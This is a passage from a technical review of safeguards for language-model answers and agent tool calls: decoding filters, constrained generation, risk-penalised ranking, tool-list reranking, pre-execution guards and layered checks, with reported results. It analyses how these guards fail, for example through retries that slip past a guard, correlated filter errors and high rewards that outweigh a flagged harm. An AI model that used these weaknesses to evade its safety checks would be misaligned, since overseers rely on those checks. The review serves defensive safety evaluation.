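c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

With p = 90% and c = 0.5, that is 11%. Real estimates are inexact, so the team tunes c on a sample of safe answers to keep unnecessary interventions below a chosen rate.

Exact values would also make every answer safe, as long as the system always found a candidate that reached the threshold. A finished answer has a value of 1 or 0, so the filter would reject the last token of any unsafe answer. In practice, unsafe answers therefore come from estimation errors and from step 4.

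The table shows the share of harmless answers on three sets of prompts. For the last column, the team added random errors to the value estimates, with a standard deviation twice that of the estimates.

| Prompts | No filter | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding | Value-filtered, with added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
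| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

The filtered answers also stayed closer to the original model's answers than the competing methods' answers did, and were about as helpful or more helpful. But the settings in the table allowed the filter to intervene in 45% to 85% of safe answers, depending on the prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both supplied the safety labels for training and judged the results, so harmful answers that it misclassified as safe counted as safe in both training and evaluation.

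Ranking whole answers after filtering can undo part of the filter's safety gain. If 6.5% of the filtered answers to every prompt are unsafe, a pool of eight contains at least one unsafe answer 42% of the time, compared with 75% without the filter. A reward model that gives unsafe answers higher scores would tend to pick them.

### Giving unsafe actions zero probability

Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, argue that developers should prevent unsafe actions during generation instead of filtering them out afterwards. They consider filters fragile because the rules have to anticipate every violation that an unconstrained model might produce. In their design, C is the set of permitted actions and the agent draws from

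π_safe(a) = π(a)/π(C) if a is in C, and 0 otherwise.

While the model writes an action, the system blocks every token that would lead outside C. An agent with read-only access to a database, for example, could not write a command that deletes records.

A system that draws complete actions until it gets a permitted one has exactly the same distribution. Einbinder and colleagues use this equivalence to run their filter. Blocking during generation can save computation, but it doesn't make the rules more accurate. The system can still produce a harmful action that the rules wrongly permit, so developers still have to anticipate the violations when they define C.

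Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the choice among permitted actions. Suppose a model starts half of its actions with A and half with B. All the actions that start with B are permitted, but only 1% of those that start with A are. If the system generates complete actions and discards the forbidden ones, about 1% of the remaining actions start with A. If it instead blocks only the tokens that make a permitted ending impossible, half of the actions still start with A. The agent then takes the permitted A actions far more often than the original model did, so any flaw in the rules for those actions matters more.

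Checking an action before it runs requires a yes-or-no rule that a program can apply, such as "read-only access." A program can't check "don't mislead the customer" this way. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that checking actions offers stronger guarantees than moderating text, but requires precise specifications written by hand. Writing these specifications becomes harder as agents take on more open-ended work.

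### When a high reward outweighs a known violation

The penalty that Chittepu and colleagues subtract during ranking gives each answer the score

reward − λ × cost,

where the cost model estimates harm. Suppose λ is 2. A harmless answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 0 scores 3. A harmful answer with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3 scores 4 and wins, even though the cost model has correctly recognised the harm. This happens whenever the extra reward exceeds λ times the extra cost, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such an answer.

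Chittepu and colleagues choose λ so that the average cost meets a budget. Average cost falls as λ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the right value. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.6, so 0.6 points of extra reward make up for one extra point of cost. The budget applies only to the average, so very harmless answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. The calculation also assumes soft selection of a fixed strength. The calibrated λ met the budget in best-of-n tests, but developers who change n should check it again.

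On 1,024 test prompts, separate reward and cost models rated the answers from best-of-n without the penalty as highly harmful. The calibrated penalty gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't retrain the model, and a larger penalty mainly reduced helpfulness. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, the size of the penalty made almost no difference. The team attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's difficulty in separating helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. However, the reward and cost models come from the same project as the preference data used to train the ranking models, so the two sets of models may share some errors.

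### A limit on average risk

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, replace the penalty with a limit. Their system gives each candidate i a probability π_i and solves

maximize Σ π_i M_i, subject to Σ π_i Δ_i ≤ T,

where M_i and Δ_i are the candidate's helpfulness and risk compared with a standard refusal, and T is the risk budget. The system then draws an answer from this mixture, or refuses if no mixture fits the budget. If every risk score is off by at most ε, lowering the budget by 2ε keeps the true average within the original limit.

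High helpfulness cannot raise the average risk score above the budget, but the mixture can still include a risky answer if a safer one balances it. The limit is also weaker than it looks because the scores are logarithms of probabilities. An even mixture of one answer with a 90% chance of being unsafe and another with a 0.1% chance has the same average score as a single answer with a 3% chance, yet it is unsafe 45% of the time.

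The main test used 440 harmful requests, each with 16 existing answers that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3 scored the risk for every decision rule, so only the rule changed. A fixed threshold drops answers above a risk cutoff and picks the most helpful of the rest. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report that the mixture chose safe answers for 419 requests, compared with 338 for the best fixed threshold.

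The paper's detailed results support a smaller advantage for the mixture, since they give 392 safe choices, not 338, for the strictest threshold. The expected unsafe rate was 10.9% for that threshold and 15.5% for the mixture, so the threshold was safer by this measure. The two measures probably disagree because the count uses only the most likely answer in each mixture. Choosing the answer with the best safety rating gave 436 safe choices, although a judging model rated its refusals slightly less informative than the mixture's (1.99 and 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 3). The experiment shows that the decision rule matters when the scorer stays the same, but it doesn't show that a mixture is safer than a strict threshold.

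### Limiting the tools on offer

An agent with access to thousands of tools usually receives a short list for each task. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks tools by relevance − λ × risk. Relevance and risk both lie between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.1, so a tool loses at most 0.1 points for risk. An optional rule filter then allows only one tool of medium or higher risk on the five-tool list, unless too few other tools qualify.

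The table shows results for 1,000 requests and a library of 2,032 tools. For requests that need a risky tool, the last column shows how often at least one such tool was on the list.

| Ranking method | Risky tools on the list | A needed risky tool made the list |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on relevance only | 18.8% | 66.0% |
| With risk penalty | 14.5% | 48.9% |
| With risk penalty and rule filter | 7.3% | 39.7% |

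Without reranking, 17.6% of the tools returned by the original search engine were risky. Adding only the rule filter reduced this to 6.6%, so the filter accounts for most of the improvement. The filter uses the same risk labels that define the measure, so a low figure is almost inevitable. The labels are also uncertain, since a human auditor assigned exactly the same risk level to only 60% of 150 tools. Li and colleagues did not run the tools, so the results measure exposure to risky tools rather than harm.

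Removing a tool limits all later selection, because no candidate can call a tool the agent doesn't have, however many are generated. But the ranking uses only the tool's description, which doesn't show whether a file-deletion tool will remove one temporary file or a whole archive. If the tool stays on the list, a later selector can still choose a dangerous use of it.

### Reviewing plans and tool calls

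A guard that reviews a tool call just before execution has more information to use. The one in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the call's complete arguments, but not the agent's reasoning. The run ends if the guard blocks a call, and errors and timeouts count as blocks.

Ordinary text moderators are less suited to this job. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes every file depends on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible. A more elaborate guard isn't necessarily better. In *ToolSafe*'s (2026) tests, a guard that was itself an agent took about eight times as long per check as a trained guard model and was much worse at detecting unsafe calls.

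Other guards let the agent try again. When the guard in *OSGuard* (2026) blocks an action by an agent that operates a computer, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent can refuse the task or revise the call, and the guard checks the revision.

Each retry is another chance for an unsafe proposal to get past the guard, just as each extra candidate is when a filter checks whole answers. If every proposal is unsafe and the guard lets 10% of them through, allowing up to five independent proposals raises the chance of an unsafe action from 10% to 41%. Feedback may lower this figure by leading the agent to a safe alternative, or raise it by helping the agent find a version that the guard misses.

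If developers can state the rules exactly, a program can enforce them on every attempt. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each call against a policy written in the proof language Lean. On the τ²-bench benchmark, agents without a guard carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the state of the system. The guard rejected 1,702 calls, and none of them went through. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% with a guard that explained its decisions, and 68.9% with one that only refused. Only the drop with the refusal-only guard was statistically significant. Retrying a forbidden call doesn't make it more likely to pass such a check, but the check blocks only what the policy forbids.

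### What a second check adds

Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are unsafe, and a filter passes 10% of the unsafe ones and 95% of the safe ones. Of all proposals, 0.5% are unsafe and pass, and 90.25% are safe and pass. The unsafe share of accepted proposals is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 90.25) ≈ 0.55%.

A second filter with the same error rates reduces this to about 0.06% if its errors are independent of the first filter's. If it makes exactly the same errors, it changes nothing. The table also includes a second filter that copies the first one's result half the time and otherwise works independently. The last column assumes that the system draws 100 candidates and that any unsafe candidate that passes filtering outranks all the safe ones.

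| Second filter | Unsafe share of accepted proposals | At least one unsafe action in 34 | Unsafe winner among 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55% | 17% | 39% |
| Independent errors | 0.06% | 2% | 5% |
| Half of its verdicts copied | 0.31% | 10% | 24% |
| The same errors | 0.55% | 17% | 39% |

A second filter with independent errors also rejects 5% of the safe proposals that passed the first. With a ranking this unfavourable, the system still returns an unsafe proposal 5% of the time.

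Two prompts to the same model are likely to share many errors, since verifiers tend to accept mistakes that resemble their own. Checks that look for different things should share fewer errors. LlamaFirewall, a system in the overview by *guardscope* (2026), combines a detector for attempts to bypass a model's safety training, a comparison of the agent's behaviour with its stated goal, and a scan for insecure code. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) places separate guards on the request, the plan, the research and the final report, and refers uncertain cases to a person.

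### Checks at several stages of the same tasks

Two studies add checks at different points while keeping the tasks the same, though neither varies the number of candidates. *SAFEMIND* (2025) gave a GPT-4o agent a picture of a scene and an instruction, and had it write a sequence of actions. The study then added three safety modules, one at a time. The first works on the instruction, the second on the plan and the third on the finished sequence of actions. The table shows the share of safe results for four kinds of task.

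| Modules | Dangerous instruction | Dangerous surroundings | Order of steps matters | Explicit safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 37.2% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Instruction | 42.4% | 56.1% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| Instruction and plan | 56.9% | 72.6% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| All three | 58.1% | 72.8% | 78.5% | 92.5% |

The early modules helped most when the instruction itself was dangerous, such as pouring hot water near a dog, or when the scene made it dangerous, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. They barely helped with explicit requirements, such as pouring oil into a pan within two steps of switching on the stove. The last module added 14 points on these tasks, where only the final sequence shows whether the agent met the deadline. The agent completed about as many tasks with all three modules as with none.

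The first two modules look up relevant safety rules and add them to the agent's prompt, so they change the proposer. Only the third module rejects anything. The order of the modules also affects each one's measured gain. The third added just 1.2 points on dangerous instructions, but it might have added far more without the other two. The safety rules came from 300 of the benchmark's tasks, which the team left out of the test, so the modules may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of danger.

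*MAS-Guard* (2026) compared checks on groups of cooperating agents under attack. Without protection, 27.1% of attacks succeeded. Fixed rules about message routing, format and permissions reduced this only to 26.4%, while a guard on each agent reduced it to 7.8%. Adding checks on the topics of messages between agents reduced it further, to 5.1%. These extra checks helped most on one set of attacks, ACIArena, where the success rate fell from 23.8% to 12.0%. Overall, they reduced the success rate by about a third compared with the guards alone, whereas an independent filter that stops 90% of attacks would have reduced it by 90%. The extra checks may share the guards' errors or simply be weaker, and measuring them on their own would help to tell which.
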